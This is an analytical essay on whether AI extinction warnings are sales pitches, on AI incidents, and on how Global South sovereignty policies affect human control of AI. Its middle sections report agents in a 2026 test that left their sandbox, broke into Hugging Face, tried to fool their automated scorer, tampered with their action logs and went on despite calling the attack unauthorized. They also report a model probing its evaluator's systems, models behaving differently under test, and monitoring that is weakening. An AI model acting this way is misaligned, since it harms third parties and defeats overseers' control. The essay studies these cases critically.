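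Experts do not agree that extinction is the main worry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists from many countries which three of 24 areas of AI risk concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by centralised power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. The short period probably kept some people from choosing more distant dangers. One respondent to another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), said the biggest risk was that people dismiss catastrophe as impossible, while another was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

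News coverage is harder to judge. Swoboda and colleagues cite search data in which public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as fear of extinction spread. But warnings of extinction dominated the news for a while in September 2026. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, finds it odd that one junior researcher's resignation could set off so much debate and political activity, and complains that journalists rarely questioned where the claims came from. This is evidence of how much coverage the warnings got, but not of which stories they replaced, which could have been unrelated to AI. Researchers could check by counting stories about data workers and biased software published before and after Coxon resigned, in Delhi and São Paulo as well as London.

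Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but say that some trade-offs probably exist. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Their conclusion seems fair for American lawmaking, but it is too strong for summits. Almost nobody has gathered evidence on institutions in the Global South.

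### What AI firms gain from the warnings

If the warnings about losing control of AI are a sales pitch, we would expect companies to give them only when they help sales, and people with nothing to sell to give them rarely.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media and culture at Boston College, argues that a warning can be both real and a form of advertising. Serazio points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering going public, at valuations of perhaps a trillion dollars.

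Yet Serazio has also studied more than seventy television advertisements for AI, and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Companies apparently prefer to talk about getting work done when they advertise to customers. They may reserve talk of extinction for investors and governments, but critics usually make a broader claim than that.

Swoboda and colleagues note that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, typically played down risks. They also cite former OpenAI insiders who complained to the American financial regulator in 2024 that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees reporting safety risks. A company that profited from every frightening story would have little reason to suppress such reports, though it might want to choose which frightening stories people heard.

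Some critics say the warnings also attract money to the industry. The paper on global AI rules quotes earlier work by one of its authors, who wrote that rich countries' talk of existential risk intensifies investment "with colonial injustices as collaterals". Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT appeared several months before the best-known warnings of 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues reasonably think a popular product explains the boom better.

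A company can also act on a warning at its own expense. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos, although it wasn't slowing development broadly. Keeping a model off the market means giving up sales. But investors also learn that the company has an even better model, so a determined critic could call the decision marketing too. The theory would then explain anything a company might do, which makes it hard to test.

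Many people who give the same warnings don't work for AI firms. Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians and people from civil society signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside the executives. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and told the BBC in September 2026 that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable". Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning, said, "This is not a marketing stunt."

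These cases make it hard to treat all the warnings as a sales pitch, but they are weaker evidence that the warnings are correct. Coxon's resignation shows sincerity, but it doesn't rule out what Ball argues, which is that people in the industry now believe its myths. People who are skilled at building models are also not necessarily skilled at predicting how those models will affect the world in ten years.

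### Motives and the truth of a warning

A warning should count as weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to give it even if it's false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI could escape human control. A company that profits from fear might have a 90% chance of warning the public if the danger is real and an 80% chance if it isn't. Its warning should raise the reader's estimate only to about 11%. A scientist with nothing to gain might have a 60% chance of giving a warning if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't, so the scientist's warning alone should raise the estimate from 10% to 25%.

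These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate the limit of the argument from commercial interest. The argument can show that a company's warning is almost worthless as evidence, but not that the danger is less likely than the reader thought before hearing the warning, unless companies are more likely to warn people when there is no danger.

The better method is to examine the claim itself. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (Mohamed El Louadi, 2025), a critical study from the University of Tunis, does this for two of 2025's most alarming publications on AI. It identifies the chain of events that both depend on: AI rapidly improves its own intelligence, becomes superintelligent and turns out to be lethally misaligned. Researchers can investigate each of these steps without knowing how anyone is paid.

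### The intrusion at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about misalignment. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, announced a break-in to part of its systems on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) called the intrusion the work of an autonomous AI agent system "end to end", but the company didn't yet know whose system it was. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and reported the break-in to the police.

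To work out what had happened, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial AI models, but their safety systems blocked the work because those systems couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers.

Five days after the announcement, OpenAI (2026) admitted that the intruders were its own models. It had been testing how well they could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their tendency to refuse dangerous requests for this test. It described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. The agents were supposed to work alone, without open internet access, but they found ways to message one another and get online, and then entered Hugging Face's systems.

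OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account published in August, says that many of the agents involved had tasks that seemed impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from this group. The agents rarely gave up, and as they kept trying, some adopted riskier methods that had less and less to do with the task.

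OpenAI also let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they noted it.

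OpenAI had said in an early account that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed more interested in how the automated scorer worked. Many could already produce the required answer by cheating and were trying to make it look as if they had earned it. They wrongly assumed that the scorer checked for this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

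### Whether anything went rogue

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, argued in July that the agents had done what OpenAI built them to do. The test rewarded breaking into systems, OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards, and nobody was supervising each step. Newport cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings of a "breakaway hacking incident" and that its staff were unsurprised when one happened. On this view, the incident happened because OpenAI was careless as it raced to catch up with Anthropic. Seymour adopted the argument in September and concluded that "nothing went rogue."

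OpenAI's own findings support much of this. It repeated the test with the instructions and software its customers normally get, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Its monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had switched it on for these tests. One internal team had seen an agent sending messages and getting online in late May, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it.

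Fortune (2026) adds that the models had not chosen their own goal, since OpenAI had given them the test. That is true of the final goal, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. Suppose a company hires a locksmith to open a practice safe, and the locksmith, unable to open it, breaks into another firm's office to find out how the examiners give marks. The company didn't ask for the burglary, although it did hire someone to defeat locks and perhaps should have watched more closely.

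Some agents described the problem accurately. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", but might still lead to a solution. A few refused to take part and called the activity unethical, but Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. These remarks show that a model can state a limit correctly and then ignore it, though they don't prove that the models have a conscience. Teaching models the rules may therefore not be enough.

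Newport says that plans made by language models are "often misaligned with our intentions", which is close to what safety researchers mean by misalignment. The two readings therefore differ more over the meaning of "rogue" than over what happened. Hundreds of the agents did serious things that no human directed, but nothing suggests that they had malice or a will of their own, so whether they went rogue depends on whether the word implies either.

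The incident is harder to reconcile with Seymour's claim that a "goal" in a language model is only a pattern in its output, which can't give rise to new goals. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information that might be useful to the group. Others took risks that would probably make them fail their own tasks so that the group could learn something. Whether or not we call these aims "goals", pursuing one led the agents to adopt others that nobody had given them. Theories of how AI might seek power depend on that step, and until recently most of the evidence for it came from games and small experiments.

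The agents did not go much further. About a fifth of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with records of their own actions, but whenever they gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. OpenAI stopped the test runs on 19 July, eleven days after the agents set up the message board used in the attack. The usual definition of loss of control requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, and here it was neither. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", meaning evidence that loss of control could happen.

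Each company also drew a lesson that suits its business. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business relies on openly shared models, said that AI safety "will be solved in the open". OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, encouraged people who defend computer systems to apply for that access. These interests are a reason to treat the lessons with caution, but the break-in happened regardless of which lesson is right.

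The word "rogue" shouldn't affect who pays for the damage either. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Delangue believes there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. A court could accept that and still hold OpenAI responsible for testing dangerous software carelessly. Birhane says in one sentence that people control the systems they make and are responsible for them. The incident contradicts the claim about control but not the one about responsibility.

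The problem also occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a cautious government organisation with no AI products to sell, which suggests that carelessness at one ambitious company is not the whole explanation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which agents took "sustained action against real people" that went beyond their task. AISI had given the agents internet access, and they misused it in a small number of runs. The institute paused its riskiest tests for several weeks and tightened its controls. In a separate case, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system. It set off a security alert but did no damage. Impossible tasks seem to be a common trigger, and any large organisation will eventually give its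 software one.

### Results from current tests

These incidents led at least one company to raise its estimate of the danger. In its safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The higher rating reflected greater uncertainty after the incidents, not a measurement showing that a model was more dangerous.

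Companies can also try to train such behaviour out of their models. After the intrusion, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold and expanded its use of rewards for models that recognise a broken or impossible task and stop safely. It is also building training exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. The hundredfold drop OpenAI measured came from the instructions and software around the models, so it doesn't show that this training works. Even at a hundredth of the July rate, a company running many thousands of agents could see a lot of break-ins, though a hacking test probably provokes far more break-ins than ordinary office work would.

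A model may also behave well in a test because it has detected that it is being judged. The July agents put a lot of effort into guessing how the scorer worked. A model that can do that might also behave more carefully in tests than with customers. A model that does well in every test may also behave well in ordinary use, but the test results alone can't establish that.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI systems will always behave as intended, so people also have to monitor the models in use. Developers commonly have one AI system check another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while it works. This works only if the text is readable and related to what the system then does. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make such checking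 possible across AISI's tests of new frontier models and found many of them weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Even if OpenAI's monitors would have caught the July agents, as it claims, they may therefore be less likely to catch those agents' successors.

None of this comes close to establishing a 10% chance of extinction. The July agents were trying to pass a test. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to pursue a harmful aim for much longer, gain power over things that people need to survive, and defeat people trying hard to stop it. No test has shown a model doing all of that. In El Louadi's chain, the incidents are evidence of misalignment, though not of lethal misalignment, and they provide little evidence about whether AI will rapidly make itself superintelligent.

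Tests can't rule out a catastrophe either. A good result covers only the situations the testers thought of, and OpenAI's testers had not thought of this one. It would be more informative to see what models do when someone tries to stop them. The warnings would deserve much more weight if agents under realistic conditions repeatedly hid from their operators or moved themselves elsewhere to avoid a shutdown. They would deserve less if more capable models reliably gave up on impossible tasks and accepted correction, even when they had no reason to suspect a test.

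## Whether policies against dependence also keep AI under human control

Governments that depend on foreign AI firms are already signing contracts, so they can't wait for better tests of the risk of losing control over AI. Those that want more independence might keep data in the country, build their own computing infrastructure or join other governments in bargaining with the firms. These policies also affect who can correct or stop an AI system that goes wrong, and some make it harder to do so.

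### What governments have signed

Four texts show what governments have agreed on. Representatives of the European Union and 28 countries, including Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, supported *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. In July 2024 African governments adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). The leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance in 2025. Ninety countries and two international organisations endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

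| Text | Uses of "control" over AI | Uses of "sovereignty" or "sovereign" |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Two, about frontier AI that doesn't do what people intend | None |
| African Union strategy | One, in a summary of an earlier human rights resolution | Six, about states, data, digital tools and AI capability |
| BRICS statement | None, though it asks for "ultimate authority and oversight from humans" | Four, about states, data and digital policy |
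| New Delhi declaration, from India's Ministry of External Affairs | None | One, about states |

The Bletchley Declaration connects control to "alignment with human intent" but doesn't specify which humans. A system that did exactly what its American developer intended would satisfy that wording, even if people in Kenya objected to it.

The African Union's one mention of human control is more specific. In Resolution 473, from 2021, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on African states to maintain human control over AI and said this requirement should become a human rights principle. This was two years before the Bletchley summit. The commission therefore reached the idea through human rights law, which weakens the suspicion that Africans took it from Western AI safety circles.

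The strategy's recommendations don't use the phrase, but some would help put it into practice. One is for a regional ethics board to review plans for new, large-scale AI systems that could significantly affect African societies. The strategy also calls for the African Union Commission to lead Africa's part in global debates on the "existential risks of AI". Its six mentions of sovereignty are mostly about outsiders, such as the warning that AI from outside Africa may undermine national sovereignty.

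The BRICS leaders use sovereignty to mean that each country may write its own rules and develop its own technology. Their guidelines exclude military AI, where losing control could be especially dangerous. Their main fear about artificial general intelligence is that a few actors will own it and create "new forms of technological dependence", and they don't discuss what would happen if those owners couldn't control it.

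The New Delhi declaration mentions neither human control nor human oversight. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and its passage on secure AI recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". It mentions sovereignty only once, in a promise that countries will respect it as they cooperate.

Brazil, India and Kenya supported both the Bletchley and New Delhi texts, as did Britain and the United States, so the signatures don't fit a split between rich countries that care about control and poor ones that care about sovereignty. The wording probably depends more on who hosted the meeting and what it was for. Counting words is also a crude method, since the BRICS leaders asked for human authority over AI without using the word "control".

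The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is the work of 40 experts who don't represent their governments. The panel, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, warns that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. It also warns that countries relying on foreign models can end up using AI without "practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit". The report therefore covers two kinds of control that writers on digital colonialism and AI safety tend to discuss separately.

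Governments discussed AI a few days later at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports that 163 countries sent delegations. Human oversight was on the programme, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said the question was whether people would govern AI together "or let it govern us". United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026) reports that he also said societies were undergoing an experiment "without a plan, and without consent", which is close to the argument from imposed risk.

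The meeting's results were more cautious. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, unequal capacity, human rights and the need for cooperation. The list does not include keeping advanced AI under human control.

In a submission to the dialogue, CCG and GNI (2026) asked the UN to preserve both "democratic oversight" and "digital sovereignty". They were right to list these separately, because a state can have authority over AI even if its citizens can't challenge how it uses that authority.

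A state can also claim authority that its officials fail to use. Moloto (2026) recounts in *The illusion of African AI sovereignty* that South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026. Journalists soon discovered that officials had used AI to help write it, and that the software had made up some of the academic references. The officials still had control and could have checked the references, but they didn't. The passive form of losing control begins with this kind of failure to check.

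### Keeping data and computers at home

Data localisation laws require companies to store some kinds of data in the country where the data originate. Critics often call these laws nationalist and say they break up the internet. New America's *Re-Coding Agency* (2025), which introduces a series of essays on digital sovereignty, cites a reply from the Indian researcher Arindrajit Basu. He argues that countries that want to protect their citizens and build an industry have few alternatives, because servers in the United States hold most of the world's data and a handful of companies control it.

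Localisation makes it easier for a local court to obtain the records that investigators need to find out why an AI system did something. But it doesn't change what the system does, so a model that rejects valid claims will reject them just as often if the claims are kept in Dakar.

A strict data sovereignty law can even make an AI system harder to check. The African Union appears to count such laws, along with slow connections, among the reasons African researchers struggle to use computers abroad. Suppose a Kenyan university wants to test a medical model on real patient records, but the only powerful enough computers it has access to are in Europe. If the law forbids sending the records there, the university will have to find computers in Kenya, use invented records, or skip the test.

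Public computing centres would solve that problem by letting researchers examine a company's model without renting computers from that company. But Africa has few large data centres of any kind. The African Union's strategy cites a 2023 count in which the continent had 15% of the world's people but only 1.8% of its 5,364 larger data centres, or about 97. The strategy also estimates that African data centres meet only about a tenth of the demand.

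New America warns that Nvidia and Huawei sell national computing centres as a route to independence while tying the buyers to their own systems. The warning is fair, but depending on a chip supplier is usually a less urgent problem than depending on a cloud company. A cloud company can cut off a ministry overnight, whereas if a supplier stops selling chips, the computers the ministry already has may work for years.

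The main advantage of a national centre for human control is that officials can inspect it and cut its power. The main drawback is that it gives people another place to train or run a dangerous system. Which matters more depends on whether anyone checks what users are running. The African Union's strategy notes that power cuts are common in most African countries, so a centre should stop risky work automatically whenever its monitoring equipment fails.

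New America asks "sovereignty for whom?", a question that applies to both policies. The national police can easily get access to data and computers that are kept out of a foreign company's reach. New America gives the example of India, whose public digital systems may strengthen surveillance even as they bring more people online.

### National and open-weight models

A government could go further and train its own model, although few have the money. The United Nations panel reports that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world. It suggests that countries may have to pool their data, money, computers and staff.

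A national model would greatly reduce dependence. The country could choose the languages and training targets, and keep the records of how its engineers built the model. If the model assumed that every child lived with two married parents, citizens would at least know which officials were responsible. This would help with the mismatch that most concerns critics of digital colonialism.

Training models domestically would do much less about a system whose aims nobody shares. Ireri and colleagues point out that developers everywhere train models with the same mathematics, so a Nigerian model could learn the wrong aims as easily as an American one. A new team would also have less experience of finding such faults. If ten more countries trained powerful models, ten more teams might make a serious mistake or skip a test to save time.

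For now, this extra danger is probably small. A national model well behind the frontier would be less capable of deceiving its supervisors or resisting shutdown. The danger would grow if the country caught up, as many governments hope to do.

Open-weight models are much cheaper because another developer has already paid for the training. The United Nations panel says they have a "sovereignty advantage", since sensitive data can stay in the country and the developer can't withdraw access. According to the panel, outsiders have no control over a proprietary model and a "medium" amount over an open-weight one. But the developer has as much ability as possible to prevent misuse of a proprietary model, though still not enough, and almost none with an open-weight one, because anyone can retrain it for a harmful purpose.

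Open weights can also help people study misalignment. One method is to train a second, simpler program on a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. Anyone can try this on an open-weight model, but outsiders need the company's permission to access a closed model's internal activity. The BRICS leaders support open-source AI partly because it lets researchers "scrutinize, audit, and contribute to" AI systems.

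### A ministry changes models

Suppose a West African ministry cancels its contract with an American firm and installs an open-weight model on its own servers. The model still reads child benefit claims and approves the routine ones without a clerk's signature.

The ministry gains jurisdiction over the whole process. If a mother appeals a rejection, a judge can order officials to produce the records and run her claim again on the same version of the model. Under the old contract, the firm might have retired that version or refused to hand over its records. The ministry also no longer has to worry that the firm will raise its prices, or that the US government will cut off foreign users, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

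The ministry also gains a local off switch, but this adds less control than it seems to, because the ministry could always have stopped sending claims to the American firm. Under the old arrangement, it couldn't keep the model running if the firm or the US government wanted to stop it. Under either arrangement, switching off the model is practical only if enough people still know how to process claims by hand, and half the clerks have moved to other work.

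The ministry still doesn't know whether the model is misaligned. The published weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what the model has learned just by reading them. An open-weight release also needn't include the training data, so officials may not be able to find out why the model rates certain surnames or village records as less trustworthy.

Monitoring gets worse because the ministry sees only its own cases. Suppose that in one claim out of every 100,000, the model makes a mistake and then alters the file to hide it. The ministry handles 50,000 claims a year, so it should expect this about once every two years and would probably miss it. A firm hosting the same model for 1,000 similar customers should expect it about 500 times a year. The firm has a much better chance of noticing the pattern, if its contracts allow it to look and it does. OpenAI had a suitable monitoring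 system in July 2026 but hadn't switched it on for the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Ministries in different countries could recover some of this advantage by reporting faults to one another. The United Nations panel mentions public databases of AI incidents at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. If 200 ministries used the same open-weight model and reported every altered file they found, they would learn about the fault much sooner than any of them would alone.

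Correcting the fault would still be slow. A firm that hosts a model can replace a dangerous version for all its customers overnight. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a warning and a new version, then hope that people install it. Nobody can recall the old weights, so a criminal who prefers the faulty version can keep using it.

The ministry did little to cause this last problem. The developer made the weights public, and they would still be on thousands of other computers if the ministry had stayed with the American firm. But a government does share responsibility if its national policy is to urge developers to publish their most capable models. A minister could therefore reasonably use existing open-weight models while opposing the release of much more dangerous ones.

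The ministry would probably want to retrain the model for local languages and benefit rules, but the United Nations panel warns that retraining can weaken or remove a model's safeguards. Current models already produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. The ministry should therefore retest the model after each change, in every language that claimants use.

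Requiring clerks to sign every claim again might not help much. The panel says adding a human reviewer to every step doesn't automatically improve results. It recommends using people where a case is uncertain, depends heavily on context or requires an ethical judgement. In the ministry, clerks could decide all claims for children whose births were never registered, and the model could handle claims with complete papers.

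The panel also complains that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement. The ministry could set its own, such as requiring that staff be able to stop the model within five minutes and reverse any decision within thirty days. It could also switch the model off one day a month to check that the clerks can manage without it.

The ministry probably gains more than it loses if the model only reads forms and decides claims, provided the ministry pays for the testing and keeps enough clerks. The case is weaker for an AI agent that can write software and has access to the government's network. A fault in such an agent could do a lot of damage before anyone in the ministry noticed, so losing the provider's monitoring would matter much more.

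### Contracts, evaluators and joint bargaining

The ministry could also have stayed with the American firm and demanded a better contract. The African Union wants governments to set standards for buying AI, and proposes public registers listing the AI systems in use, the people they affect, any incidents and how to complain. An exit clause could also require the firm to return all data in a form that another supplier can read, and to keep each version available for a year after announcing its retirement.

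Exit rights are probably the cheapest way to reduce dependence, and they make it easier for officials to stop using a system they no longer trust. But they can't make the system safe for its other users. They also wouldn't have protected anyone from the American order of June 2026, because a firm's contract with a foreign ministry doesn't bind the US government. And they are of little use to a ministry that has nobody who could replace the model.

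A local evaluation body could do more both to reduce dependence and to keep AI under human control. The United Nations panel says government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. It suggests that countries build national and regional AI safety institutes and lend regulators to organisations with more technical knowledge. The institute that Segun and colleagues propose for Africa would be an institute of this kind.

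Such an institute could look for problems that a laboratory in London might overlook, such as the panel's example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. It could also check whether a slow internet connection keeps an agent from obeying an order to stop. Both tests would help African governments choose among foreign suppliers, and the second would produce evidence about human control that people everywhere could use.

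Models may behave better in tests than in ordinary use, so evaluators may miss dangerous faults. Even if an institute in Nairobi finds one, it cannot make a company in California correct it. The institute's findings would have more influence if African governments agreed not to buy any model that failed its tests.

That would require joint bargaining, which New America also recommends, through regional coalitions. The panel cites a UN trade agency's estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance, which shows why coalitions are needed. Coalitions would mostly help small states. A firm might ignore Malawi's demand for safety tests, but would find it harder to ignore the same demand from every government in the African Union.

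Whether joint bargaining helps keep AI under human control depends on what the members ask for. If they ask for cheaper access and more data centres, they may get them and become more dependent on systems that are no safer. Asking for proof that someone can stop a system reduces both their dependence and the risk of losing control. The members may also disagree, because their interests differ. China endorsed the BRICS leaders' complaint that AI is in the hands of a few, but it is home to many of the leading developers and would gain if other members bought Chinese systems instead of American ones.

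### Limits on frontier AI

The two goals conflict most sharply over proposals to slow down AI. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development. A slowdown would give researchers more time to learn how to control one generation of models before companies built the next. But American and Chinese firms are already far ahead, and a limit could preserve their lead and leave poorer countries permanently dependent on them.

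The strength of this objection depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some scale of ability, the best Indian model scores 60, and both gain 20 points a year.

| Rule | What happens to the 40-point gap |
|---|---|
| No model anywhere may score above 120 | It closes in three years, since the American developers must stop after one |
| All developers must halve their speed | It stays at 40 points |
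| Only licensed firms may go above 80, and none of them is Indian | It grows without limit |

A ceiling for everyone would therefore help the countries that are behind, as long as they could still buy chips and hire engineers. Licences would hurt them most. The 2025 proposal for a single US-led project with first claim on the best chips resembles the licensing rule, so critics of digital colonialism have good reason to oppose it.

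Even a ceiling would leave the leading countries with some advantages. American and Chinese firms would keep their existing customers and profits, and the two governments' militaries might keep systems hidden from inspectors. A country that took three years to reach the ceiling could find that every large buyer had already signed a long contract with another supplier.

Writers and leaders from the Global South have taken positions that support each side, most of them before the September calls. India's Strategic Foresight Group wants proof that dangerous systems are under adequate control, and Abungu and colleagues want host countries to be able to pause the training of misaligned models. Both proposals could delay the development of frontier AI.

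The BRICS leaders, however, say that all countries have the right to "benefit from, develop, and use AI" whatever their stage of development, and call for fewer barriers to building it. Payal Arora, who grew up in India, opposes policies based on Western anxiety. *The LLM Mirage* objects to safety rules that hold back local developers.

These positions are closer than they seem. The BRICS leaders also want a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence, and many of the AI tools that poorer countries need are far less advanced than frontier systems. The United Nations panel reports that AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Almost any limit on the most powerful general-purpose systems would still allow a program that examines photographs of eyes.

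Other uses are harder to separate. A bank in Lagos may need a very capable model to find flaws in its software before criminals do. If such models were above the ceiling, the bank would have to do without one, while criminals might obtain one illegally. Southern governments therefore have good reason to help decide where the ceiling goes.

One way to give them that power is a shared veto. For instance, a developer wanting to train a model above the ceiling might need permission from the United States, China and two-thirds of a council of other countries. Countries facing the danger could then refuse permission, which would largely answer the complaint that nobody had asked them. But members might exchange their votes for aid or trade deals. The veto would also work only if the American and Chinese governments were willing to stop their own firms, because the council couldn't shut down data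 centres in those countries itself.

Another answer is for rich countries to share the benefits by paying for computing centres elsewhere and providing cheap access to any model below the ceiling. The United Nations panel mentions a Global Fund on AI, proposed by the Secretary-General, as one source of money. The panel also says that wider access to computing would weaken the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support". That would be true only if the recipients owned the computers or had a firm right to use them, because otherwise a donor could still threaten to turn them off.

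The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that sharing a technology's benefits may not win over a country that objects to unequal rules. The treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being. The others agreed not to acquire any, and in return got help with peaceful nuclear energy and a promise of disarmament talks. Most countries accepted these terms, but India refused to sign because it considered them unequal, and it later built nuclear weapons.

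A limit on AI would be fairer than that treaty if it applied to American and Chinese firms from the start. Such a limit would also be harder to negotiate, because the two countries with the most to give up would have to agree. If they refused, a coalition of Southern governments could still decline to buy the most dangerous systems or host their training, but it could not stop the firms from building them at home.
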